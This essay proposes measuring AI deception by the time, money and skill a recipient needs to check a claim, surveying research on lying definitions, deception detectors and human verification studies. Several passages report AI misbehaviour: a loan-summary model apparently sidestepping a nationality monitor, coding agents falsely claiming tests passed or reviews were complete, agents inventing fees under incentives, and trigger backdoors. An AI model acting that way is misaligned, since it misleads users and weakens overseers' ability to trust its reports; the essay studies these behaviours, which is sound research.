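# Measuring AI deception by what it costs the recipient to check

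## The proposal and the terms it uses

Researchers test the honesty of AI systems mainly by counting failures in evaluations, which are tests that run a model through set tasks and score its behaviour. The tester typically compares the model's statements with the facts, or with what the model seems to know, and reports how many fail, counting each failure equally. A different measure is how much time, money and skill the recipient needs to find out that a statement is false. The recipient is the person, organisation or AI system that receives the statement and may act on it.

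Suppose a user asks an AI assistant for the capital of Australia and it answers Sydney. The user can discover the error with a search that takes seconds. Later the user asks for help with a report on hospital staffing, and the assistant writes that 62 per cent of hospital managers plan to cut night shifts, citing an industry survey behind a paywall. The survey exists, but the assistant invented the figure. To discover this, the user has to buy the survey or find a colleague with a subscription, and then read all of it to confirm that the figure is not there.

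A plain count scores these two statements the same, but under the proposal the survey figure counts for more. The evaluation weights each false claim before adding it to the model's score. The weight rises with the checking cost, which is the time, money and skill a given recipient needs to settle whether a claim is true, to a stated level of accuracy. A plain count is the special case in which every weight is one. Checking cost is separate from the stakes, which are the loss the recipient suffers by acting on a false claim. A wrong dose for a common medicine is easy to check because the packet gives the right one, but it can still do great damage.

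### False claims and knowing falsehoods

A claim is a statement that is either true or false. It is false if it does not fit the facts, whatever the cause. The model may have guessed, relied on outdated information, or had the right answer and given a different one. Only the last case is a knowing falsehood, meaning a claim that the model internally represents as false when making it.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) turn that idea into a working definition. An exchange contains a knowing falsehood if the model's final reply asserts at least one statement that the model believes to be false, given everything that came before the reply. Nobody can observe a model's beliefs directly, so they accept any of three kinds of evidence. First, the conversation may contain clear evidence, as when a search tool has just returned one figure and the model reports another.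 Second, a tester may remove the pressure to lie from the prompt, changing as little else as possible, and find that the model now gives the opposite answer. Third, the model's training may be evidence of what it believes, since a model could hardly have learned to predict its training text as well as it does without learning that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

This definition gives an awkward result for the two statements above. "Sydney" probably counts as a knowing falsehood, given the training evidence, even if it was a slip. The survey figure may not count, because the model may have had no belief about what hospital managers told the survey. The survey was never in the conversation and perhaps never in the training text, and there was no obvious pressure to remove. So a test restricted to knowing falsehoods could record the error that takes the user seconds to check and miss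 the one that takes an afternoon and a paid subscription.

A statement that the speaker believes is false can also turn out to be true, as Hollinsworth and colleagues accept in a footnote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives a standard example from Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner, meaning to mislead the guards, tells them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. The comrade has in fact moved there, and the guards arrest him. The prisoner lied, on the usual definition, even though the statement was true. A test of honesty should record such a case, but a weighted count of false claims would miss it because the claim wasn't false.

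### Deception, misleading truths and persuasion

Another difference between lying and deceiving is that only deceiving requires someone to end up with a false belief, which is why the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "deceive" a success verb. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can deceive by accident. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, Steffi tells Paul about a talk on "Lewis and the Christians", meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and Paul expects it to be about C. S. Lewis. Some philosophers would say that Steffi deceived Paul. Many others use the word only for intentional cases and would say that she merely misled him.

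Writers on AI disagree in much the same way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) requires a deliberate attempt to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, count any output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs, whether it arose from training or from a goal. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) also does not require intention, but it does require that the recipient's resulting action benefit the system. A definition between these suits the proposal best. Deception is causing a false belief, either on purpose or as a result of training that rewarded doing so, and the statements that cause the belief may be true or false. This definition excludes Steffi's accident but includes a model whose training rewarded confidently making things up, even if the model has no aims.

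A misleading truth is a true statement chosen or framed so that the recipient draws a false conclusion. This kind of deception needs its own term because a count of false claims misses it. In the encyclopedia's example, John asks Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week, and Mary answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. Her answer is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. John could check every word of it and still not learn that she had seen him. Shi and colleagues reviewed 50 benchmarks (standard test sets) that bear on deception by language models. All 50 tested for fabricated content, but only three touched on misleading truths, and none made them its main subject.

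Persuasion is broader than any of these. It means changing what people believe or do by talking or writing to them. A persuader may use true claims, false claims or both, and may leave the listener better informed. High persuasiveness alone is therefore not evidence of dishonesty, though it affects how much damage a dishonest system can do.

### Why deceptive intent is hard to label

If testers could reliably tell which false statements a model made in order to deceive, they might prefer to count those and ignore the cost of checking. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) explain why they usually cannot in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. The paper concerns strategic deception, where a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. To label an example as strategic, a researcher has to make claims about what the model believes and wants, and Smith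 and colleagues find that the usual test settings do not support such claims.

Misleading behaviour can be a reflex, as when a stick insect fools birds without trying to. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden, may be trying to mislead its owner or may only have learned that whining opens doors. An experimenter can try to find out by watching what the dog does when the owner is plainly sceptical. Smith and colleagues see the same ambiguity in a model that other researchers trained to summarise loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any open mention of nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. This could be a plan to get past the monitor or just as easily a habit, and Smith and colleagues guess that it is a habit.

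Role-play adds a second source of doubt. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model plays a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House after a security incident, and the President asks whether everything is safe. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that it was, and added stage directions describing its rigid posture and expressionless face. MASK would score the reply as dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed it was deceiving anyone. When they asked it what job the writer of such a prompt most likely had, it very often answered AI safety researcher or machine-learning engineer.

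A prompt can also change what the model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it kept claiming to be Qwen when questioned and was hard to persuade otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. They conclude that the first prompt may have changed the model's belief about itself. If so, the model was sincere when it falsely said it was Qwen.

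Defining deception by knowing falsehood instead of intent solves only part of the problem. Smith and colleagues consider this change and find that a version of each difficulty remains. A model trained to answer wrongly after a trigger phrase may know that its answer is wrong, or may have learned that the trigger changes which answer is right. Hollinsworth and colleagues say their own definition avoids many of these problems but not all. It is hard to establish what a model knows even in a test designed to do so. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) describes customer-service simulations that first establish whether the model knows that a customer is entitled to a remedy. But the model also makes up fees, deadlines and system limits, which count as false claims although nobody has verified what the model knew about them. The testers therefore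 compare these results with runs that had no conflicting incentive, where the deception rate stayed at or below 2.1 per cent in the models they report. This is decent evidence that the incentive produces the falsehoods, but it does not show what the model knew when it made any particular one.

### Measuring the effect on the recipient

Checking cost does not depend on why the model made a claim. Shi and colleagues give the example of a model that tells a user, "This supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety." The model may lack good information and have produced a plausible sentence. It may have had access to mixed or negative evidence but agreed with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may be pursuing a goal that the false belief serves, such as keeping the user engaged. In all three cases, checking the claim takes the same work of finding the trials and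 judging their quality. A tester can measure this by giving the claim to people who resemble the intended recipients, letting them use their normal tools, and recording how long they take, what they spend and how many reach the right answer. The tester has to know the truth beforehand but does not need to know anything about the model's inner workings.

The drawback is that checking cost measures an effect on the recipient and not motive, which still matters to developers. Shi and colleagues point out that better training signals and calibration can reduce falsehoods that arise as a side effect of training, while strategic deception calls for constraining the system's objectives and detecting when its goals have diverged. A model with a high weighted score needs attention either way, but developers can't tell from the score which remedy to try.

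Checking cost also does not show whether the recipient believed the claim. *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) measures that directly. In one of its simulated conversations, a seller describes a house to a buyer, and after every turn a language model estimates what the buyer now believes about the house's features. The gap between those beliefs and the actual features, called belief misalignment, matched human judgments of deception more closely than a count of falsehoods did, and it can also capture statements that are true but misleading. However, the paper's formal model assumes a buyer who takes nearly everything the seller says as true. Belief misalignment therefore describes what happens to a recipient who never checks. Checking cost complements it by describing what it would take for that recipient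 to do better, and neither measure requires a theory of the seller's intentions.

### Where the idea comes from

The proposal draws on fact-checking, the economics of inspection and research into overseeing AI. Fact-checkers cannot examine everything, so they have long had to decide which claims are worth their time. *VEX-Bench* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this concern to AI testing. It prompts models to write misinformation and rates each article on five scales, one of which is verification cost. That scale runs from claims that a reader could debunk within a minute to sets of claims that need experts and may never be settled. The overall score weights all five scales equally, and the other four cover such things as potential harm and resemblance to legitimate journalism. The raters judge the effort from the text alone, without trying to check anything, so their rating is closer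 to a first impression than to a measurement of effort. Because the models were told to fabricate, the results show what they can produce for a propagandist but little about how honestly they answer ordinary users.

The inspection strand concerns sellers and buyers, and regulators have acted on it for decades. Under a policy statement from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 1983), a commercial practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect the consumer's choice. The seller need not intend to deceive, though intent can serve as evidence. Where a product is cheap, often bought and easy for consumers to evaluate, the Commission says it will look closely before it issues a complaint, because a seller who depends on repeat custom has little to gain from a lie that buyers will soon discover. This is a rough way of weighting deception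 by how hard it is to check, an idea first applied to language models forty years later.

In AI research, the matching concern is called scalable oversight, which covers methods that let people with limited time and skill judge the work of more capable AI systems. Some of that work trains models to give answers that are easier to check. The closest work to the weighting itself comes from a group at Fudan University that studies models which describe images. In *Steering the Verifiability of Multimodal AI Hallucinations*, Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) argued that such models' false statements, or hallucinations, are "not equally problematic". All of their volunteers caught the error when a caption called a cloudy sky cloudless, but only 20 per cent did when a caption wrongly said that a boat was made of wood.

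The central idea comes from a later paper by the group, *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?* (Pang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), which puts numbers on the difference. They had five people judge each item within 20 seconds and gave it a weight of one minus the share who judged correctly. If four of the five were right, a model's error on that item has a weight of 0.2. If only one was right, the weight is 0.8, so the error counts four times as much. They average these weighted errors into a measure of risk and train models to keep it within a set limit. They did this partly because of an experimental result. When they trained one model for accuracy alone, it made fewer mistakes, but in a blinded test with ten participants, people detected 60 per cent of the false descriptions it still produced, down from 70 per cent before the training.

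Their weight is still quite different from the proposed one. It is based on how often people make mistakes when they glance at a picture, and it leaves out the money and expertise that checking can require. It applies to every kind of error and doesn't separate out knowing falsehoods. It is also set for each question regardless of the model's answer, so an absurd answer to a hard question gets the same penalty as a subtly wrong one.

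Two other works come close to the proposal. *HALLMARK* (2026) sorts fabricated citations into three tiers of difficulty and weights them 1, 2 and 3, but it grades the tools that detect them, not the models that write them. Luberisse (2025), in *Verification Cost Asymmetry in Cognitive Warfare*, expresses expected verification cost as a sum of human steps and machine time, and compares it between populations with different tools. That verification is meant to establish where a document came from, and an authentic document can still be wrong. Extending Pang and colleagues' weighting to the invented survey figure would mean replacing the 20-second glance with a measure that includes a subscription fee and an afternoon's reading.

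## What counts as the cost of checking a claim

The cost of checking a claim depends on the claim itself, the person checking it, the tools they have and how sure they need to be. To check the invented survey figure in the hospital report, a user without a subscription would have to buy the survey and spend an afternoon reading it. If the assistant had claimed only that the survey exists, the user could have confirmed it on the publisher's website in a minute. A workforce researcher who knows the survey well might remember that it never asked about night shifts. With a searchable copy, the original user could find every mention of nights in minutes. Someone who only wants a rough idea might stop at the publisher's free summary, while someone about to quote the figure in court would read the whole survey and perhaps write to its authors.

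A simpler definition makes the cost a property of the text alone. *PA-User* (2026) simulates a person who reads AI-generated content with a limited budget of effort. Each check costs a fixed amount plus an amount that rises with the item's difficulty, and the simulated person stops when too little of the budget is left for the next check. The difficulty score comes from surface features such as variation in sentence length, which help to tell AI writing from human writing but are weak evidence of whether a sentence is true. This definition would also assign the same cost to a sentence whether the workforce researcher or a first-year student was checking it.

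### How the required accuracy changes the cost

*More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) calculates how many claims a reviewer must check to reach a given level of confidence. A reviewer receives a document of 80 claims and thinks it equally likely that all are sound or that exactly two are false. If the reviewer checks claims at random and finds nothing wrong, it takes 40 checks to be 80 per cent confident that the whole document is sound, 53 to be 90 per cent confident, and 79 to be certain. For a document of ten claims, again with two possibly false, 80 per cent confidence takes 5 checks and 90 per cent takes 7. The model assumes that the reviewer never misjudges a claim and has no idea where errors are likely to be, so a real reviewer could need more checks or fewer.

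The number of checks a reviewer needs also depends on the stakes. In the same model, the reviewer should accept the document only if the probability that it is sound is at least L/(V + L), where V is the gain from accepting a sound document and L is the loss from accepting an unsound one. If the loss is four times the gain, the reviewer needs 80 per cent confidence, which takes 40 checks. If it is nine times the gain, the reviewer needs 90 per cent, which takes 53. A tester who wants to separate the cost of checking from the stakes therefore has to set the same level of accuracy for all the claims being compared. Otherwise high-stakes claims will seem harder to check merely because people check them more carefully, and an evaluation that also weights by stakes will count the stakes twice.

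Comparisons between tools also need to hold accuracy fixed. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people judged whether AI-generated answers about a document were correct. They worked faster with retrieved passages or an AI-written explanation than with the whole document. But the explanations also led them to rely more on the answers and made them worse at spotting wrong ones. At least some of the time saved came from checking less well, so that part doesn't count as a lower checking cost.

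### The work of checking

Checking starts with noticing that a claim needs it. Then the recipient has to find evidence, judge it and sometimes wait.

Checking a claim starts with noticing that it may need checking. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) includes this step in its definition of verification, which begins with pausing before endorsing an output. An experimenter who hands people a claim and asks whether it is true has already done this step for them. Someone reading a forty-sentence answer has to decide forty times whether to pause, which takes effort even when the model has made no mistake.

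Finding evidence can account for most of the cost of checking a claim. Huang and colleagues estimated the cost of running an AI fact-checker on the misinformation articles in their benchmark. Web searches made up roughly two-thirds of the total, and the language model's reading and reasoning made up the rest.

Judging evidence depends most on skill. A user can find trials of an anxiety supplement online in a few minutes and still be unable to tell a good trial from a bad one. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, call this the "judgement burden", the expertise and effort a learner needs to separate usable AI output from unusable. They argue that it is greatest for weaker students, because checking an explanation requires knowledge those students lack. They cite an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received similar advice from an AI mentor. Stronger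 businesses did better with it and weaker ones did worse, because their owners chose to follow different parts of the advice.

Waiting takes little effort, but the answer may come too late to be useful, so testers should record waiting time separately from work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) timed what happened after users challenged false or unsupported reports from AI systems that write and run software. They counted the time the agent spent responding or running tools, but not the gaps before the user's next message. Their measure therefore mostly reflects how long users had to wait, and is little guide to how hard they worked.

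*Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* (Ma, 2026) breaks down the work of checking a scientific paper in more detail. A reader has to identify the central claims, locate the evidence for each, and recover the assumptions, including unstated ones. The reader must then check that the evidence supports the claims, decide whether the methods suit the question, and keep track of limitations and contradictions. Most of this work is judgment, and Ma thinks it takes a lot of effort partly because of how scientists write. An author starts with a network of claims and supporting evidence and flattens it into prose, and the reader has to rebuild the network before testing it.

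Ma also points out that the author does the work of structuring the argument once, while every later reader, reviewer or AI system that wants to check it has to do that work again. Ma proposes that authors publish the network alongside the paper, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that this saves readers more work than it adds for authors. The list also leaves out repeating the experiment, which for some claims would take far more resources than everything on it.

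### Comparing one group of recipients with another

The formula in Luberisse makes the dependence on recipient and tools explicit:

Cost(P, D, Π) = E[human steps + α × machine time]

P is a population of recipients, D is the mix of claims they encounter, and Π is the procedure they use to check those claims. E is the average over that mix, and α sets the weight of a unit of machine time relative to a human step. Luberisse calls the ratio of one population's cost to another's the verification cost asymmetry. In a worked example, people without special software need about 75 steps to authenticate a government economic report, and people with it need three, so the ratio is 25 to 1.

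The report in that example is fictional, and Luberisse estimated the steps without watching anyone take them. The paper also mentions a user study with 240 participants, but its few lines on the study don't let a reader judge the result or repeat the test. The three steps establish only the report's provenance, not whether its unemployment figure is correct.

The ratio is still useful for describing how unequal two groups of recipients are. To measure checking cost, the formula would need to include money and account for differences in skill. It treats every human step as equal, a simplification Luberisse admits. An evaluation that weights individual claims would also need the cost of checking each one, not an average over many.

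### Properties that are easy to mistake for checking cost

The cost of checking a claim is separate from whether anyone could check it in principle. Readers could always check a claim about the number of commas in a ten-volume history, but it would have taken weeks with only the printed books and takes seconds with a searchable text.

How plausible a claim sounds is also separate from how hard it is to check. The claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia sounds right to many people, but a search disproves it at once. It might take a trip to an archive to settle the odd-sounding claim that an obscure eighteenth-century bishop owned forty clocks. Plausibility does affect the first stage of checking, because people are less likely to pause over something that sounds right. The 20-second judgments that Pang and colleagues collected probably measure a good deal of plausibility, along with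 the difficulty of the check.

The effort of producing a claim is also a poor guide to the effort of checking it. Ma argues that the labour of writing a scientific paper used to keep out some unreliable work, and that AI has weakened this filter without making papers comparably easier to check. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) rates tasks separately by how novel they are and by how far a machine can check the result. A new algorithm that comes with a set of tests is easy to check, while a routine business report still needs a person to review it. In extreme cases in mathematics, a computer may take minutes to check a proof that took months to find.

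Finally, checking a claim is different from persuading other people that it is false. Someone who attended a meeting may know immediately that a published account of it is wrong and then spend months failing to convince anybody. That person's checking cost was close to zero. The cost of the months of argument belongs in the debate about refutation, which involves an audience and its willingness to listen.

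### Checking before and after acting

Economists sort goods by when a buyer can learn their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson distinguished search goods, which buyers can inspect before paying, from experience goods, whose quality they learn through use. Clothes are an example of the first and wine of the second (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter 2011, *The Economics of Credence Goods*). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even afterwards. Car repair is a typical case. The customer can tell whether the car now runs but not whether it needed all the work on the bill (Chiu and Karni 2020, *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*). A second opinion costs money, and in medicine it may require another invasive procedure.

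Claims divide in much the same way. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) treats medical, financial and legal advice given with the help of generative AI as credence goods, but one answer can contain all three kinds of claim. A financial assistant may state a fund's annual fee, which the user can look up before investing. It may say that a transfer will take one day, which the user will learn by making it. It may also say that the fund suits the user better than the alternatives. Even ten years of returns may not show whether that was true, because a good choice can turn out badly. The kind of claim also depends on the recipient, since a mechanic can judge another mechanic's bill.

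The cost of checking an experience claim depends on when the recipient checks it. Barzel (1982), in *Measurement Cost and the Organization of Markets*, uses this to explain warranties. Finding every defect in a new car would cost the maker a great deal, but the owner finds them with little effort by driving it, so the maker sells the car with a promise to repair them. An AI system's claims usually come with no such promise, so the relevant cost is that of checking before acting, unless the loss from a false claim is small and the recipient can use the lesson next time.

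### Work reports, unrecorded conversations and forecasts

Suppose a coding agent reports that it ran the tests and the software works. The user can rerun the tests, but that shows only whether they pass now. To learn whether the agent ran them, the user needs a record of its actions. The claim that the software works is broader still. Yang and colleagues describe a case in which an agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the real program and told the user that the plug-in should start normally. The test had passed, but the plug-in hung as soon as the user tried it.

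With a log, part of this checking becomes easy enough to automate. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) compares each agent's final message with its command log and flags, among other things, any case where the agent claims that tests passed but ran none. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) asked agents to review sets of files and used the transcripts to see which files they had read. In 52.8 per cent of the reviews that missed at least one file, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. A user with only the final message could not have told these false claims from true ones without repeating much of the review.

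A claim can be hard to check even with a log. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes an agent that said its final program produced the required reports on both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. A user would have to compare the delivered file with each earlier version to discover this. Yang and colleagues examined 395 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. For 56 of them, the records didn't contain enough information about the state of the work to establish what the discrepancy was. Whoever decides what an agent records therefore partly determines how much work its users must do to check its claims.

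The checking cost is harder to state for a claim about an unrecorded conversation. Suppose an assistant makes phone calls for its user and reports that a supplier agreed to deliver by Friday. The user can ring the supplier, which takes five minutes and gives a fairly reliable answer, although the supplier may have forgotten or may prefer to deny it. If there is no other evidence, spending more will not raise the accuracy much further. Checking the claim to 80 per cent confidence therefore has a modest cost, but nobody can state a cost for reaching 99 per cent. An evaluation should put such claims in a separate category, much as Yang and colleagues label some claims "unresolved". If it treated the cost as infinite, one false claim about a phone call would outweigh every other error in the test.

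Nearly all the cost of checking a forecast is waiting. If an assistant predicts that a clinic will close by June, a recipient who can wait until July will learn the answer with almost no effort. A nurse who must decide in March whether to take a job there can only check present facts behind the forecast, such as whether the board has discussed closure. A forecast of a 30 per cent chance is even harder to check, because neither outcome shows it to be wrong, and testing it takes a long record of similar forecasts. People sometimes make agreements that remove the need to check. Barzel explains authors' royalties this way: estimating a book's sales in advance is expensive, and the sales will become known anyway, so author and publisher agree to split whatever comes in.

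### One check on behalf of a million people

The private checking cost is what one recipient spends to settle a claim alone. The shared checking cost is what a whole group spends when one person checks the claim and passes on the result. If a million people each spend an hour checking a claim, the total is a million hours. If one person checks it and the others each take ten seconds to read the finding and decide to trust it, the total is about 2,800 hours. Almost all of that time goes to reading the finding and deciding to trust it, so making the finding easier to see and trust would save more time than making the original check faster.

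Barzel describes the same saving in a market for oranges. If the seller sorts the fruit, each orange gets one inspection. If buyers pick through the bin, each orange gets at least one and some get several, and the buyers end up paying for the extra inspections. In lecture notes on Barzel's paper, Maloney (2004) adds that repeated inspection is wasteful only where buyers all care about the same quality, because buyers who want different things each have a reason to look. One good check that a drug trial enrolled 400 patients is enough for everybody, but a claim that the drug suits a patient has to be checked separately for each one.

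Dang and Nguyen studied a small version of this arrangement. A teaching assistant on an economics course with 85 students checked AI-generated podcasts, question sheets and study guides against the lecture materials before anyone received them. The share of marks below the 60 per cent boundary fell by 24.7 percentage points relative to the comparison. But the students also had more to study from, so the result does not show how much the checking contributed. Interviews suggest that the label "academically verified" gave students a reason to use the materials, but that they still spent some effort checking for themselves.

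A shared check also spreads any mistake to everyone who relies on it. If people checked separately, some would get it wrong, but others might correct them. Yang and colleagues see this danger in software work. Once a false report has passed review, the next developer or agent will probably read the report instead of retracing the work, and possibly nobody will check it again.

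## What checks cost people and what they miss

Checking a claim takes effort, and the checker may still get the answer wrong. A researcher can hold either effort or accuracy fixed and measure the other. In a fixed-accuracy test, people work until they reach an agreed standard, such as being right 90 per cent of the time, and the researcher records how much time and money they spent. In a fixed-time test, everyone gets the same few seconds or minutes, and the researcher records the miss rate, the share of false claims that people accept as true.

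Checking time and miss rate can each mislead on their own. Checking time falls when people work more efficiently, but also when they skip steps. The miss rate depends on the time limit. With 20 seconds per claim, people would do about equally badly on a claim that takes two minutes to check and on the invented survey figure, which takes an afternoon and a subscription. With ten minutes, they would catch the first and still miss the second. The miss rate also leaves out true claims that people wrongly reject, so a useless checker who rejects everything has a miss rate of zero. A good study therefore needs to report the effort, the share of false claims accepted and the share of true claims rejected.

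### The fastest check missed the most

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) give enough information to work out all three in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, an experiment they ran at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online panel. Each person judged 15 short answers that an AI system had written from three articles about conserving threatened animals, and on average 30 per cent of the answers were false. The researchers made the false answers by asking the same system for plausible but incorrect ones, then editing them to match the true ones in format and detail. One article reported that nest predation on a large grouse fell from 53 to 22 per cent after predators were fed to keep them away from the nests. The false answer gave a 35 per cent rise in breeding success and a 70 per cent drop in predator sightings.

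One group of 54 people could open the full article. A second group of 54 saw three paragraphs picked out by a search algorithm, and a third saw an explanation written by an AI system.

| What people could consult | Seconds per correct judgment | Overall accuracy | Answers accepted | False answers accepted (calculated) | True answers rejected (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 26% | 9% |
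| Three retrieved passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 19% | 16% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 60% | 2% |

The last two columns are a calculation from the averages in the paper, and they assume that exactly 30 per cent of the answers in each group were false. Call the miss rate m. The answers people accepted consist of some true ones plus a share 0.3m of false ones. The answers they judged correctly consist of the same true ones plus the false ones they caught, a share of 0.3(1 − m). Subtracting the second from the first removes the true answers and leaves 0.6m − 0.3, so:

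m = (share accepted − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

For the group with AI explanations, this gives (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6, or about 60 per cent. These figures fit the statistical tests Irons and colleagues ran on the false answers alone. The group with explanations did significantly worse than each of the other groups, and the gap was wider with the group given retrieved passages than with the group given the full article. The small difference between 19 and 26 per cent may be due to chance.

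Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The groups' scores were close enough that the differences could be chance, so anyone comparing their times would conclude that an AI explanation cuts the time needed for checking by 45 per cent with little loss of accuracy. But the people with explanations accepted most of the false answers as well as nearly all the true ones. Which group scores higher overall therefore depends on the base rate, the share of a source's claims that are false. If only 5 per cent of the answers had been false and people had behaved in the same way, the group with explanations would have been right 95 per cent of the time and the group with the full article 90 per cent, even though the first group would still have missed 60 per cent of the false answers.

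The figure of 25.4 seconds covers only correct judgments. By the same arithmetic, in about 85 per cent of the correct judgments in that group, people were accepting a true answer. The figure therefore mostly reflects how long that took, and catching a false answer may have taken much longer.

The explanations could have made people worse at telling true answers from false ones, or just more willing to accept any answer. Psychologists separate these two effects with a measure called d′, which is z(false answers rejected) − z(true answers rejected), where z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve. The calculated shares give a d′ of about 2.0 for the full article, 1.9 for the passages and 1.8 for the explanations. These values are close, which suggests that the explanations mainly made people more willing to accept answers. The estimate is rough, because the 2 per cent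 figure would change a good deal if people had judged only a few answers differently. All three groups were about equally confident in their judgments, so people did not notice that they were accepting more false answers.

The explanations were also one-sided. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was correct or not, but they instructed the AI to justify each answer. It sometimes objected to false answers anyway. An AI instructed to look for errors might help people much more. The harm was limited to answers that combined several points, such as an article's main finding. For simple answers, such as where a study took place, the three groups were about equally accurate.

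Paying more people to check would lower the miss rate in some of these conditions but not others. If three people independently judged each answer against the full article and the majority decided, the miss rate would fall from 26 to about 17 per cent, at three times the cost. With the AI explanations it would rise from 60 to about 64 per cent, because most people accept a false answer and a majority vote makes that outcome more likely. People also tend to misjudge the same claims, so the improvement with the full article would probably be smaller. For some ways of checking, no number of extra checkers will bring the miss rate down, and a fixed-accuracy test would have no cost to report.

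### The price of checking from scratch

Irons and colleagues gave every participant either the source or something drawn from it, but someone who receives a claim in ordinary life usually has to find the source first. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) report the cost of something closer to that. They had language models answer 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media, then split the answers into 1,913 separate claims. Three professional annotators judged every claim. Each judgment took about three minutes and cost about $2.50, for a total of about $7.50 per claim.

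The price leaves out some of the most expensive work. A program searched the web for each claim and gave the annotators up to ten pages from approved sites. They could not follow links from those pages or use anything that required a login or payment. The researchers also excluded PDF files, because reading documents dozens of pages long would have cost too much. Under these rules, the annotators could not settle 29 per cent of the claims. The invented survey figure would almost certainly have been among them, because the survey is behind a paywall. The buyer would then have paid $7.50 to learn only that the free pages did not contain the answer.

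The $7.50 is therefore the average cost of trying to check a claim, whether or not the annotators settled it. The whole job cost $14,632, and the annotators found 1,179 claims to be either supported or refuted, or about $12.40 per settled claim. They found 250 false claims, so each one cost about $59 to find. Even these figures are too low for a measure that holds accuracy fixed, because the annotators stopped on the claims that would have cost the most to settle.

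Niwa and colleagues also reduced the work of checking with a rule about claims that something has *not* happened. If none of the pages mentioned the event, the annotators marked the claim as supported. This is sensible enough for a claim that the weather agency has made no announcement about an April heatwave, but if the search misses the one relevant page, a false claim is marked as supported. Two more annotators later relabelled 50 of the claims, and both matched the original label in 94 per cent of cases. They used the same passages as the first annotators, so this tests whether people read the same evidence consistently, not whether the search found the right evidence.

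An average answer contained about 11 claims, so checking a whole answer cost roughly $85. Only a quarter of the claims directly addressed the user's question. A user who checked those and ignored the background information would pay about $21 per answer.

Thinh, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)*, left more of the work to participants, who had to decide which claims to check. They gave 22 people an article about the film industry and the data behind it, covering 1,724 films. A browser extension provided an automatic AI fact-checker, an AI chat, a searchable table and a charting tool. Sessions lasted 24.3 minutes on average and produced six verdicts, or about four minutes per verdict, including the time spent reading the article.

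Four minutes is over five times as long as people spent on each answer with the full article in the CSIRO experiment, but people still did not reliably catch the misleading claims. The researchers had planted six claims in the article, which gave them 79 verdicts to compare with known answers. Participants were right in 42 of 45 verdicts on the true claims but in only 15 of 29 on the misleading ones. The automatic fact-checker was right in 12 of those 29. Most of the mistakes came from one claim, which correctly said that dramas have the highest average rating on the film site IMDb but then concluded that audiences universally prefer serious storytelling. People who checked the rating found that it was correct, and many then approved the whole claim.

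The miss rate of nearly one half comes from only two misleading claims and depends heavily on that one sentence, so it shouldn't be applied to misleading claims in general. But the participants reported a lot of experience with charts and data, and their average confidence was 6.35 on a seven-point scale. A recipient with less practice could easily spend longer and make the same mistake.

### How long professionals take

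Papers on automated fact-checking often begin with an estimate of how long the work takes professionals. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) gives several hours or days, while *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (Fan, Piktus and colleagues, 2020) gives 15 minutes to one day. Both cite the same 2015 symposium paper, *The Quest to Automate Fact-Checking* by Hassan, Adair and colleagues, and the survey also cites a second source from 2017.

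Bill Adair, the Duke University journalism professor who co-wrote the 2015 paper, has also given other estimates of how long a fact-check takes. Nordic APIs' *Automated Fact Checking*, an article on a trade blog, credits him with a range of 15 minutes to two days. In *Turning Computers into Fact-Checkers*, Adair and Yang (2014) wrote that each claim takes hours of research, in addition to the hours that fact-checkers spend looking for claims to check. The widest range, 15 minutes to two weeks, comes from a speaker named Wilkinson, who was presenting the tools of the British charity Full Fact. In a report by the journalism institute Poynter (2022), Wilkinson attributes the difference to how hard the data are to find.

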